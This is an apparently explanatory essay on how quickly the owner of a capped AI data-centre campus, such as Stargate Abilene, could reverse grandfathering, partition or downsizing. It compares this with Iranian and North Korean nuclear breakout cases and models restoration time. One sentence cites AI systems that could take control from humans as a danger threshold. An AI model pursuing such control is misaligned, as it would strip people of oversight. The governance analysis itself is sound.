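# Breakout time from grandfathered, partitioned or downsized AI campuses

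## What does breakout time mean for an AI campus?

In arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need, once it starts to break an agreement, to obtain what the agreement forbids. The term is best known from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose negotiators wanted Iran to stay about a year away from having the material for one bomb. Writers on AI governance have borrowed it because several proposed agreements would restrict computing power in roughly the way that nuclear agreements restrict enriched uranium.

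Much of that computing power sits in a small number of places. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, and its *Methodology* estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Suppose governments agreed on a facility cap, an upper limit on the computing power of one site. Some existing sites would already exceed it. Governments could leave such a campus as it is (grandfathering), divide it into separate parts that each fall under the limit (partition), or remove chips until it complies (downsizing). The owner could later go back on any of these arrangements, though if the removed chips had been destroyed, it would have to look for new ones. Breakout time measures how quickly the owner could do this.

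### The parts of a campus

Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. In the usual arrangement, described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a chip sits on a circuit board with its memory, several boards make up a server, servers fill a rack, and many racks wired together form a cluster. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

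Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is a useful example because much about it is public. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were probably running by November 1, 2026. Oracle had confirmed six in September, and Epoch inferred the last two from the pace of construction. The computing hardware can draw 824 megawatts. With cooling and other overheads, Epoch's figure is 147 megawatts per building, or just under 1.2 gigawatts for the campus, which is why people call sites like this gigawatt campuses. The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average.

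Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators at Abilene. The first two buildings hold about 50,000 each of an older model, the B200, which brings the total to roughly 400,000 chips. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch also converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance. For Abilene, that number is about 1,019,000. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that an estimate of hardware power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

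For anyone who wants to reverse a limit, four parts of the campus matter.

A Texas building filing that Epoch found describes four halls, or rooms full of racks, in Building 2. If each rack holds 72 accelerators, as in Nvidia's standard design, a building has around 700 racks.

A campus also needs a fabric, the high-speed network of switches, cables and optical parts that lets many accelerators work on one training run. Each accelerator computes part of the job and must repeatedly exchange results with the others, so without the fabric, 400,000 accelerators could not train one model together. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas* reported that Crusoe, the company that developed the campus, described up to 50,000 accelerators per building on a unified fabric. A later RCR Wireless report, *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*, describes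 a plan to put all eight buildings on one network. Buildings on one campus do not always share a network, and a satellite photograph cannot show whether they do.

Abilene gets its power through two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of a gigawatt, and from on-site gas turbines. Liquid in a closed loop carries heat from the chips to rows of fan-topped chillers outside. The Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic has slightly more power capacity, spread over 18 buildings, and uses direct air cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

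### What a facility cap would limit

No facility cap is in force, and most related proposals limit something slightly different. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements and sorts their measures into categories. Five of the agreements would restrict bandwidth or latency, which limits how fast chips can exchange data. One would gather existing chips into monitored facilities. None of the categories is a cap on the size of a single monitored site.

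*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would gather chips into monitored facilities. Outside them, it would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together. A single rack at Abilene has over ten times that. Inside monitored facilities, the draft mostly limits how chips are used. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations but lets large numbers of chips remain under inspection. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) likewise assumes a limit on the computing power that goes into a training run, and sets it at about what one American data center contributes to a frontier run today. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

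Even if the worry is the training run, there are two reasons to cap the site. First, a site is easier to inspect, because inspectors can walk through a building and count racks, whereas a training run is a pattern of activity inside machines. Second, more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models, according to Epoch AI, which also finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

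Whether a campus complied with a cap would depend on the cap's wording. If the cap limited all computing power on a site, dividing Abilene into eight disconnected buildings would not help, because the same 400,000 accelerators would still be there. If it limited only *interconnected* computing power, the same division could bring the campus into compliance without removing any chips. The cap would also need to define a site. If it defined a site by who owns the chips, Oracle could comply by selling the chips in some of the buildings, even if all the buildings stayed connected.

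### Grandfathering, partition and downsizing

Grandfathering lets a campus that was over the cap before the agreement keep its hardware. The accelerators stay in their racks, the fabric stays connected, and power and cooling stay on. The agreement may or may not also limit how the owner uses the campus. Without a limit on use, the owner may continue full-scale training (one training run that uses the whole campus as it stood before the agreement), so breakout time has no meaning. It matters when use is limited, for instance when the campus may serve customers with existing models but not train new ones at full scale. Koopmanschap and Barten list measures that could enforce a limit like this, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and firmware that needs a license before the chip will run. Where such checks give too little assurance, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires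 the hardware to be switched off, with inspectors continuously confirming that it stays off.

Partition divides the campus into halls that are each under the cap and have no connection for joint training. A "hall" is whatever unit the cap allows. At Abilene the natural division is between buildings, each with about 127,000 H100-equivalents; a lower cap would mean cutting the fabric inside the buildings too. All the accelerators keep running on the same power and cooling, and only the links between halls change. Drafters could have technicians disable network ports in software, unplug the cables and seal the sockets, or take the cables and switches away. Ordinary commercial sharing is much weaker than partition. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of that Memphis campus, but such an arrangement doesn't establish whether a fabric still joins the parts. Partition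 also assumes that halls without a fast link cannot usefully train one model together. Low-communication training, a set of methods in which groups of chips exchange data only rarely, casts some doubt on that assumption.

Downsizing removes accelerators until the campus is under the cap. Halving Abilene would mean removing some 200,000 of them, or about 2,800 racks. The half-empty halls, the substations and the chillers would stay unless the agreement covered them too. The network fabric that served the missing racks could stay or go. Downsizing removes the more expensive part of the campus. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of hardware power costs $26 billion in servers and networking and $12 billion in buildings, land and utility works. Breakout time then depends heavily on where the chips end up. The owner might store them in a nearby warehouse, ship them to another country or destroy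 them, and these differ so much that they could almost count as separate options.

| Option | Accelerators | Fabric | Power and cooling | What a violator would have to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, with limits on use | All in place, running or switched off | Intact | In place | A rule, a lock or a power-off order |
| Partition | All in place and running | Intact within each hall; disabled, unplugged or removed between halls | In place and running | The missing links |
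| Downsizing | Some in place; the rest stored, abroad or destroyed | Intact for the remaining racks; idle or removed for the others | In place, with capacity to spare | The missing accelerators |

### Which clock, and where it stops

All the clocks start at the first forbidden act. That might be an engineer launching a training job at a grandfathered campus, a technician plugging in a cable at a partitioned one, or a truck leaving the warehouse at a downsized one.

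*Restoration time* runs from that act until the campus can again do full-scale training. *Breakout time* runs from the same act until a training run of the forbidden size is finished. *Detection time* runs until other parties are confident enough of the breach to act. That may be long after the first evidence appears, since intelligence analysts may disagree about what a photograph of trucks outside a warehouse shows. *Warning time* is breakout time minus detection time, which is the time the other parties have left. *Response time* is how long they need to decide on a countermeasure and make it work. An agreement protects them if the warning time is at least as long as the response time.

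It is easy to slide between restoration time and breakout time, and they are different numbers. On the day a campus is whole again, its owner has a working machine and no new model. The run itself still has to happen. A government that treats restored capacity as the danger will quote the shorter figure, and one that treats the finished model as the danger will quote the longer, and the two can argue for a long time without noticing that they agree on the facts. (The finish line is a little soft, too. Developers save versions of a model as training proceeds, so a run that someone stops near the end may still leave behind something valuable.)

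Other writers use different end points. The September 2026 essay *AI breakout time*, which applies the Iran deal's idea to a pause in AI development, measures the time to gravely dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system that could take control from humans or help an individual cause mass casualties. It recommends a target of two to three years, so that the true figure will be at least one year even if the estimate is badly off. Breakout time in this sense depends on chips, on how good existing models are, and on what researchers discover. Scher and colleagues are also thinking of superintelligence when they concede that leaving chips in existence might make breakout too quick. Finke, by contrast, starts from hardware. He proposes four months' notice for any party that wants to withdraw, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. His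 four months and the essay's two to three years aren't directly comparable, because they measure the time to different events.

### Why a party that complies should care

A government that keeps to a cap gives something up on the understanding that its rivals are doing the same. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models this bargain as a game between two countries that both pause. Each gains if both hold back, but each is also tempted to advance in secret. The prospect that the other side will find out and restart its own development while that still helps keeps this temptation in check. Gan calls the time available for this the response window, and the agreement holds only as long as the window is long enough. The payoffs in the model are assumptions, but the basic point does not depend on the mathematics. If a violator can secure its advantage before anyone can respond,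 detection comes too late to help.

Breakout time matters even if nobody cheats, because a government that expects to learn of a breach too late has a reason to stay out of the agreement or to prepare its own breach as insurance. Governments can compensate for a shorter breakout time with heavier monitoring, as Gan points out, but none will accept monitoring whose burdens outweigh the agreement's benefits.

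How much breakout time is enough depends on how the other parties would respond to a violation. In some proposals, the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them could halt a violator very quickly by withholding its key. Finke makes the more pessimistic assumption that there are no such keys, that violators face sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, and that states comply mainly to protect their reputations. Sanctions may take a long time to work, if they work at all.

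In Gan's model, the response to a violation is to restart one's own program. When both sides have capped their campuses, the complying party's hardware is under the same limits as the violator's, so its response time includes the time needed to restore that hardware. A limit that is quick to reverse therefore shortens the warning but also speeds up the response. The two effects do not cancel, because the violator has a head start equal to the detection time plus the time the other government takes to decide.

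## How was breakout time measured and tested in nuclear agreements?

In nuclear agreements, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to get enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) for one weapon. It doesn't include the time needed to design the weapon, build it and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) points out that every country has a breakout time by this definition.

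The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, defines enough material for a bomb as a "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg. Some analysts, such as Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute in 2021, count 25 kg of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, which means about 28 kg of weapons-grade material. Others count 25 kg of the weapons-grade material itself. An experienced weapons designer could manage with less, but a country building its first bomb would probably want a margin.

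Before the negotiations on the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran would have needed two to three months to produce enough material for a bomb. It had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, according to a critical essay the Foreign Policy Research Institute published during the talks. The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years and to hold up to 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% for fifteen. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* puts the resulting breakout time at twelve months or more.

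Supporters defended the one-year breakout time as giving other governments time to respond. But Gary Samore, a former White House arms control coordinator quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, said the administration needed that figure to sell the deal to Congress and allies.

### Counting enrichment work

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90% for a weapon. A centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. A single centrifuge does little enrichment, so engineers connect many in a group called a cascade.

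Uranium enters a cascade as feed and leaves in two streams, the enriched product and the depleted tails. No uranium appears or vanishes on the way, and no uranium-235 does either. If *F*, *P* and *T* are the masses of feed, product and tails, and *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each, then:

*F* = *P* + *T*

*x<sub>F</sub>* *F* = *x<sub>P</sub>* *P* + *x<sub>T</sub>* *T*

Combining the two gives the feed that each kilogram of product requires:

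*F* / *P* = (*x<sub>P</sub>* − *x<sub>T</sub>*) / (*x<sub>F</sub>* − *x<sub>T</sub>*)

In one example from *Coming Up Short* (2026), an essay of deliberately crude breakout calculations, a country enriches 3.67% uranium to 90% and leaves tails of 1.5%. This takes about 40 kg of feed for every kilogram of product, so 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 1,000 kg of the 3.67% material, more than three times what the JCPOA let Iran keep.

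The mass balance shows how much uranium a violator needs but not how much effort. For that, engineers use the separative work unit (SWU), which they calculate as

SWU = *P* · *V*(*x<sub>P</sub>*) + *T* · *V*(*x<sub>T</sub>*) − *F* · *V*(*x<sub>F</sub>*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) · ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction, so the formula measures how much sorting the machines have done. Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, does about one SWU a year. Going from natural uranium to 3.67% takes about 4.7 SWU per kilogram of product, and going from 3.67% to 90% takes about 40. (The first figure assumes tails that *Coming Up Short* prints as 0.003%. The arithmetic only works if this is a fraction, 0.003, or 0.3%.)

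Most of the work of making a bomb's worth of uranium is in enriching it to reactor grade. A violator needs 1,000 kg of reactor-grade uranium, which takes 4,700 separative work units (SWU) to produce, at 4.7 SWU per kilogram. Turning that into the 25 kg needed for a bomb takes 40 SWU per kilogram of final product, but only 1,000 SWU in total.

Henderson's figures, from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, show the same pattern, though they assume tails of 0.4%, which reduces the enrichment work required. Producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from 3.67% enriched uranium and 18 from uranium enriched to about 20%. Roughly nine-tenths of the work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches 20%. With 6,000 SWU of capacity and enough 20% uranium, a country could in theory produce a significant quantity every month. This is why the negotiators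 capped the stockpile as well as the centrifuges.

A violator can also shorten breakout time by using more uranium. Leaving 1.5% tails instead of 0.4% cuts the enrichment work in the second stage from 63 to 40 SWU per kilogram, but requires about 50% more feed.

### A month-by-month model

*Coming Up Short* uses these numbers in a simple month-by-month model. Iran starts with an operating enrichment capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and 300 kg of 3.67% uranium, roughly the JCPOA limits. Each month it installs two more cascades of about 170 IR-1 centrifuges each, which start enriching the following month. To find how many kilograms of 3.67% uranium the machines add to the stock each month, the model divides their annual capacity by twelve and then by 4.7, the SWU needed per kilogram.

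The essay then runs the race again with the pace and machines that Iran had by 2025, about six cascades a month of centrifuges that each do around 6 SWU a year. A final version takes away everything at the start, both centrifuges and uranium. American and Iranian negotiators were discussing such a "zero-zero" deal when the essay appeared. Working through its assumptions gives these stocks of 3.67% uranium, in kilograms, against the 1,000 that a bomb requires:

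| End of month | JCPOA limits, old machines, two cascades a month | JCPOA limits, 2025 machines, six cascades a month | Zero start, 2025 machines, six cascades a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 1 | 389 | 389 | 0 |
| 2 | 483 | 586 | 109 |
| 3 | 584 | 891 | 326 |
| 4 | 691 | 1,306 | 651 |
| 5 | 804 | | 1,085 |
| 6 | 922 | | |
| 7 | 1,047 | | |

With the old machines, Iran has its 1,000 kg at the end of the seventh month. Enriching it to weapons grade takes another 1,000 SWU and just under two months, for a total of nine months of processing. Technicians would also have to reconnect the cascades for higher enrichment, so the essay extends the estimate to "closer to a year", an adjustment its author admits is not rigorous.

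With the 2025 machines, Iran passes 1,000 kg soon after the third month, and total breakout time is four or five months. The zero-zero deal extends this only to six or seven months. Six modern cascades, which Iran can install in a month, add about 6,000 SWU of annual capacity, so Iran would need less than a month to replace the 5,000 SWU that the JCPOA let it keep. Removing a country's last machines can't add much breakout time if it can install new ones this quickly, and the same may be true of AI accelerators.

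All this assumes that Iran has the centrifuges ready, which the essay acknowledges is uncertain. Some of the machines that Iran installed in 2025 may have come from a stockpile. The IAEA largely lost the ability to monitor centrifuge production in 2021, and attacks have damaged the factories since. If the stockpile is gone and the factories are slow, breakout would take longer, but a government would need to be very sure of both before basing an agreement on them.

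### The dispute over stored centrifuges

People already disagreed in 2015 about whether breakout estimates should count machines in storage. The deal was going to let Iran keep the centrifuges it removed, under IAEA monitoring. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the *New York Times* that this invalidated the one-year estimate, because Iran would have about 14,000 spare machines and would obviously use them in a real dash for a bomb.

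Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied to Kuperman. Its author was not neutral, since he takes the blame in it for loose wording in an official US factsheet on the 2013 interim deal. He agreed that Iran would use the spares but said Kuperman had forgotten how long it takes to install, balance and spin up thousands of centrifuges, which tend to break if technicians rush. Iran had installed just over 5,000 between November 2011 and November 2012, and about 6,000 in the following year. At that pace, installing 13,000 would take more than two years. Inspectors would almost certainly notice the work, so other governments would learn of it near the start.

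Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its surplus centrifuges. The Brookings author thought this would be the worst possible policy. Centrifuges wear out, so a country with no spares would demand a factory to make replacements. Intelligence agencies looking for a secret enrichment plant would then have to distinguish its purchases and shipments from those of the legal factory. This argument is good if the agreement leaves some centrifuges running, as the JCPOA did. It is much weaker if the agreement leaves none, because then nobody has a legitimate need for replacements. Accelerators fail too, so a downsized AI campus would also need spares.

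The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay was more sceptical about storage. American officials hoped to slow reinstallation by having Iran disable the machines and their piping in ways that would be tedious to undo. But analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, could not think of even a hypothetical method that would take more than six months to reverse. Iranian crews could also practise the reversal in advance.

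In July 2016, six months into the deal, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that his country could restore its former enrichment capacity within 45 days. Olli Heinonen, who had once run the IAEA's inspections, found this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. Iran had removed its centrifuges intact and stored them, with their feed equipment, piping, cooling systems and electronics, at Natanz, where they had been running. Iranian technicians had by then installed more than 20,000 centrifuges.

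The two estimates are far apart. Natanz had held 15,420 IR-1s and about 1,000 of a newer model, the IR-2m, and Iran had removed over 11,000 of these machines. Reinstalling them all in 45 days would mean installing about 250 a day, but Iran had averaged only 16 a day in its best year, by the Brookings figures. If Salehi meant only the IR-1s that had been enriching, Iran would have to reinstall about 4,100, or 90 a day, still more than five times its best-year average.

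In 2012 and 2013, Iran was installing machines as it built them, under sanctions, so slow production may explain some of the difference. A country with all its machines stored nearby doesn't have this limit. The yearly average also hides periods when Iran installed thousands of machines within months. The historical rate therefore probably understates how fast a country could reinstall machines, though this doesn't make 45 days right. Salehi also had a reason to exaggerate, as he was warning the other parties to keep their side of the deal.

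Even if Salehi was right that Iran could reinstall its centrifuges in 45 days, it would have needed longer to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Heinonen estimated that Iran's pre-deal machines would need four to five months starting from natural uranium, or three months or less with all 15,000 IR-1s running. Adding 45 days for reinstallation gives roughly five or six months, most of it for enrichment. That is about half the promised year, which is a serious shortfall.

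Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, reached a similar figure by assuming that Iran could reinstall about 3,000 stored machines in three weeks. They wrote for JINSA, an advocacy group that opposed a return to the deal on its old terms, and they give no test or precedent for the three weeks. They estimate that Iran would then spend 15 weeks producing reactor-grade uranium, two reconfiguring cascades and about six on the last stages. They call the total 6.5 months, apparently by counting four weeks to a month, but about 26 weeks is closer to six calendar months. Doubling the three weeks would add less than a month. They worried more about which machines were in storage, since the advanced ones each did the work of about four to six IR-1s. They wanted Iran to destroy the advanced machines or ship them abroad.

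### Iran's return to enrichment

Iran never attempted Salehi's 45-day restoration. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in steps, and on July 7 Iranian officials announced that they would soon enrich above 3.67%. By June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran was enriching to 4.5%, with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones, and held 1,088 kg of enriched uranium. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six.

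According to Henderson, the IAEA reported in March 2021 that Iran had started enriching uranium with another advanced centrifuge model at Natanz. Iran was by then aiming for enrichment of about 20%. By February 2022 it was running 5,766 IR-1s and about 1,850 advanced centrifuges. By Misztal and Ruhe's conversion factors, this was equivalent to about 13,700 IR-1s, compared with about 10,200 before the deal.

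Iran took at most 33 months from its first breach to surpass its old operating capacity, compared with Salehi's figure of a month and a half. This is weak evidence of how fast Iran could have moved in a rush, because it was trying to win sanctions relief and kept each step small and reversible to leave room for bargaining. Much of the new capacity also came from better centrifuges, not just from reinstalling the old ones.

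Detection was not a problem, because Iranian officials told the IAEA about their breaches in advance and the agency monitored and reported them. But other governments had no clear point at which to act, because none of the steps looked like a rush to build a bomb. Estimated breakout time fell by at least half within thirteen months. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, six years after the first breach.

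In November 2026, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Since the bombing, the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections under threat of attack. It also still refused to send the uranium abroad under any deal with Washington (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

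### North Korea and the limits of disablement

North Korea is a better test of how long a reversal takes, because it reversed measures that engineers had designed to be slow to reverse. Its nuclear complex at Yongbyon makes plutonium. One plant makes uranium fuel rods, a small reactor irradiates them, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent rods and extracts the plutonium that formed inside.

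In 1994 North Korea froze the complex under an agreement with the United States. The IAEA sealed the equipment and kept cameras and inspectors there. When the agreement collapsed eight years later, in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, broke the seals and restarted the reactor and the reprocessing plant. By its own account, it then reprocessed its whole load of spent fuel in less than four months in 2003.

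For the next agreement, in October 2007, American officials aimed for "disablement", physical changes that would be harder to reverse than seals and would leave North Korea needing twelve months to start up again. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2009), a report for the US Congress, lists the eleven steps. At the reprocessing plant, for example, workers cut two of the four steam lines and removed the crane that moved spent fuel into the building. At the fuel plant they removed furnaces, tanks and lathes. In June 2008 they blew up the reactor's cooling tower.

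The United States wanted to ship the removed equipment out of the country. North Korea refused because it considered this dismantlement, so the equipment went into sealed storage at Yongbyon (Jeffrey Lewis, *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda*, Arms Control Wonk, 2008). North Korea also stopped disablement partway, having completed eight steps by August 2008. It had not finished unloading the reactor, which had to happen before anyone could remove the mechanisms that move the control rods, and it had never agreed to make its fresh fuel unusable.

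Predictions of how fast North Korea could reverse the disablement varied with the facility. *N. Korea Could Restart Nuclear Reactor Operation* (Kim, 2008) reported that Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had visited Yongbyon, expected a return to the old rate of plutonium production to take six to 18 months, depending on how far disablement got. For the reprocessing plant alone, he expected only "a month or so". He explained that workers had disabled this plant the least, according to *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* (Crail, 2008). They had dealt only with the front end, where the spent fuel goes in, because the rest contained highly radioactive waste. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, gave an estimate of weeks to a very few months.

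North Korea first reversed disablement during a dispute over the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. It halted the work on August 14, 2008, and began taking equipment out of storage. On September 24 the IAEA (2008) announced that it had removed its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request, and that North Korea planned to introduce nuclear material there within a week. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, and by November the equipment was back in storage. Monitors were on site throughout, so other governments learned of these steps almost immediately.

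North Korea followed through on its second reversal. After the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, it announced on April 14, 2009 that it was quitting the agreement and told the inspectors to leave. Analysts consulted that week for AFP's *NKorea needs time to make good on nuke threat* (2009) expected it to need three to six months to extract plutonium for one more weapon, and six months to a year to restore the complex. Eleven days after the announcement, North Korea said it had restarted the reprocessing plant. On June 13 it claimed to have reprocessed more than a third of its spent fuel. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korean Plutonium* (2009) reproduces a November statement in which North Korea said it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of August.

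Nobody could check these claims because the inspectors had left, but they are at least credible. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2009) calculated from the plant's capacity that it could process all the fuel in four to six months. At that rate, it would have processed roughly 27% to 40% of the fuel in seven weeks.

The reactor stayed off for four more years. In early April 2013, North Korea announced that it would restart it without delay. Hecker thought this would take at least six months, according to the Daily Maverick. Rebuilding the cooling tower alone could take about that long. Instead of rebuilding it, engineers connected the reactor to a new pump-house for a neighbouring reactor, according to satellite images analysed in 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013). Images from late July show no hot water flowing into the river. 38 North's *More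 Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013) treats steam rising from the turbine building on August 31 as the first sign of operation.

| Task | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the reprocessing plant | "A month or so" (Hecker, 2008); six to eight weeks (experts in Nikitin) | 11 days after the announcement, by North Korea's unverified account |
| Reprocess the 8,000 spent rods | Three to four months (Nikitin); four to six months (*Bulletin*) | About four months, also unverified |
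| Restart the reactor | Six months to a year (experts in Nikitin); at least six months (Hecker, 2013) | About five months, from satellite images |
| Restart the whole complex after all eleven steps | Twelve months (the American aim) | Never tested, since North Korea completed only eight |

The predictions were generally a little too long. The largest error was in the estimate for restarting the reprocessing plant, though North Korea may have had a head start because it had already done some of the work in September 2008. ISIS concluded that the country had reversed many of the steps faster than expected. The twelve-month aim was further from the actual time than the experts' estimates, partly because the steps remained unfinished and partly because it covered the whole complex. North Korea needed only the plant that could extract plutonium from the thousands of spent fuel rods it had in a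 pond, and that plant was also the easiest to repair.

Demolishing the cooling tower was the most visible of the eleven steps, but five years later a pipe to another building made the tower unnecessary. A breakout estimate can be too long if it assumes that a violator will rebuild what it has lost rather than find a way around it.

### Objections to the measure

A country with a single untested bomb has given its enemies a reason to attack and has little to deter them with. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay argues that Iran would want material for a test and at least one weapon, perhaps more, so its real breakout time was always longer than the official figure. Defenders of the measure mostly accept this, but they treat the one-bomb estimate as a minimum and use it mainly to compare one set of limits with another. *Coming Up Short* relies on the same defence, since it applies one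 rough method for estimating months to every deal.

To turn enriched uranium into a weapon, Iran would still have to convert the gas into metal, shape the core, and build the explosives and the warhead. Former US officials have said that this could take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put it at two. Critics therefore complain that breakout estimates make the danger look more immediate than it is. But enrichment may be the last stage that outsiders can measure, because a country can do the later work in small workshops, which are much easier to hide than thousands of centrifuges.

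Another objection is that capacity does not show intent. Iran's breakout time fell by half or more in 2019 and 2020, yet the US State Department found no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association worries that governments may treat the end of the breakout period as a deadline for military action, and that an attack could persuade the target country that it needs a bomb. It supports limits that lengthen breakout time but wants diplomacy alongside them. Governments probably still need the measure, because intentions can change much faster than an industrial plant and nobody can inspect them.

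More fundamentally, the critics question what the extra months would achieve. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay says that the United States or Israel could bomb the enrichment plants within a few weeks, and doubts that diplomats could talk Iran out of a dash already under way. A short breakout time might even deter Iran better, if Iran knew that the response would have to be military. David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, thought a short breakout time was a problem because it would leave force as the only response. The value of the extra months depends on whether a slower response, such as sanctions, would work once a violator has committed itself.

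Iran could also shorten its breakout time slowly, which the essay calls "creepout". A cap on the uranium stockpile only holds if Iran keeps diluting or exporting what its centrifuges make. Iran could claim a breakdown at the conversion plant or a shipping delay and let the stock grow. Heinonen calculated in 2016 that growth of about 100 kg a month would cut breakout time to half a year within a few months, without any extra centrifuges. A limit is easier to erode if the restricted party must keep acting to maintain it than if that party must visibly undo something to break it.

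The most serious gap in breakout estimates for declared sites is that they leave out secret facilities, which US intelligence agencies judged Iran would be more likely to use if it decided to build a bomb. The estimates can also be wrong if the declared count of machines is incomplete. Heinonen thought Iran might have thousands of advanced centrifuges, or parts for them, that inspectors had never seen. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but seventeen months later it had still not let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether there is uranium inside.

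Supporters of the JCPOA answered that, besides setting limits, the agreement gave inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, so that both routes would be slow or risky. A country that openly runs many centrifuges can more easily hide secret purchases of parts, which is one reason to keep the declared programme small even if nobody expects the violation to happen there.

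## How is breakout time calculated for a campus?

Breakout estimates for Iran start from the centrifuges it has, the rate at which it can add more, and the enrichment work that a bomb requires. The calculation for an AI campus uses three similar quantities:

- *f* is the share of the old capacity that the owner can still use for one training run.
- *R* is the restoration time in days, assuming that the missing capacity comes back at a steady rate.
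- *C* is the size of the forbidden run, in days of work by the whole campus.

Suppose an intact campus would take 100 days to complete the forbidden run (*C* = 100). An agreement has left the owner with a tenth of the old capacity (*f* = 0.1), and restoring the rest would take 60 days (*R* = 60). These numbers are illustrative, and the real values of *f* and *R* depend on the campus and on how the agreement limits it.

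The owner could leave the limit in place and train on the remaining tenth. The run then takes *C*/*f* = 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If the agreement caps the size of a site but not the size of a run, this does not break the agreement.

The owner could instead restore the whole campus first and then start training. That takes *R* + *C*, or 160 days.

It is faster to do both at once, starting on the remaining tenth and adding racks to the run as they come back. Capacity then climbs in a straight line from *f* to 1, so it averages (1 + *f*)/2 during the restoration. By day 60 the campus has done *R*(1 + *f*)/2 = 33 days' worth of full-campus work. The other 67 days' worth takes 67 more days, and the total is

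*R* + *C* − *R*(1 + *f*)/2 = *C* + *R*(1 − *f*)/2 = 127 days.

(This holds if *C* is at least *R*(1 + *f*)/2. Otherwise the run ends before the campus is whole.)

An intact campus would need 100 days to finish the model, and a restoration that takes two months delays it by only 27 days. Each extra day of restoration adds less than half a day to the breakout time, because the owner keeps training during the restoration. A government that counts the full two months as delay would overestimate the delay by more than a factor of two.

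The calculation assumes that a developer can add chips to a training run partway through. Epoch AI believes this is possible with some engineering effort. The developer would save the model, stop the run, and resume from the saved version on more chips, losing a little time at each restart.

It also assumes that capacity returns gradually. If all of it came back at once on day 60, and the owner trained on the remaining tenth until then, the run would take *C* + *R*(1 − *f*), or 154 days, a delay of 54 days instead of 27. So it helps if an agreement removes something the whole campus needs before any of it can run, such as a main power connection, and not just equipment that crews can put back rack by rack.

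### The slowest necessary step

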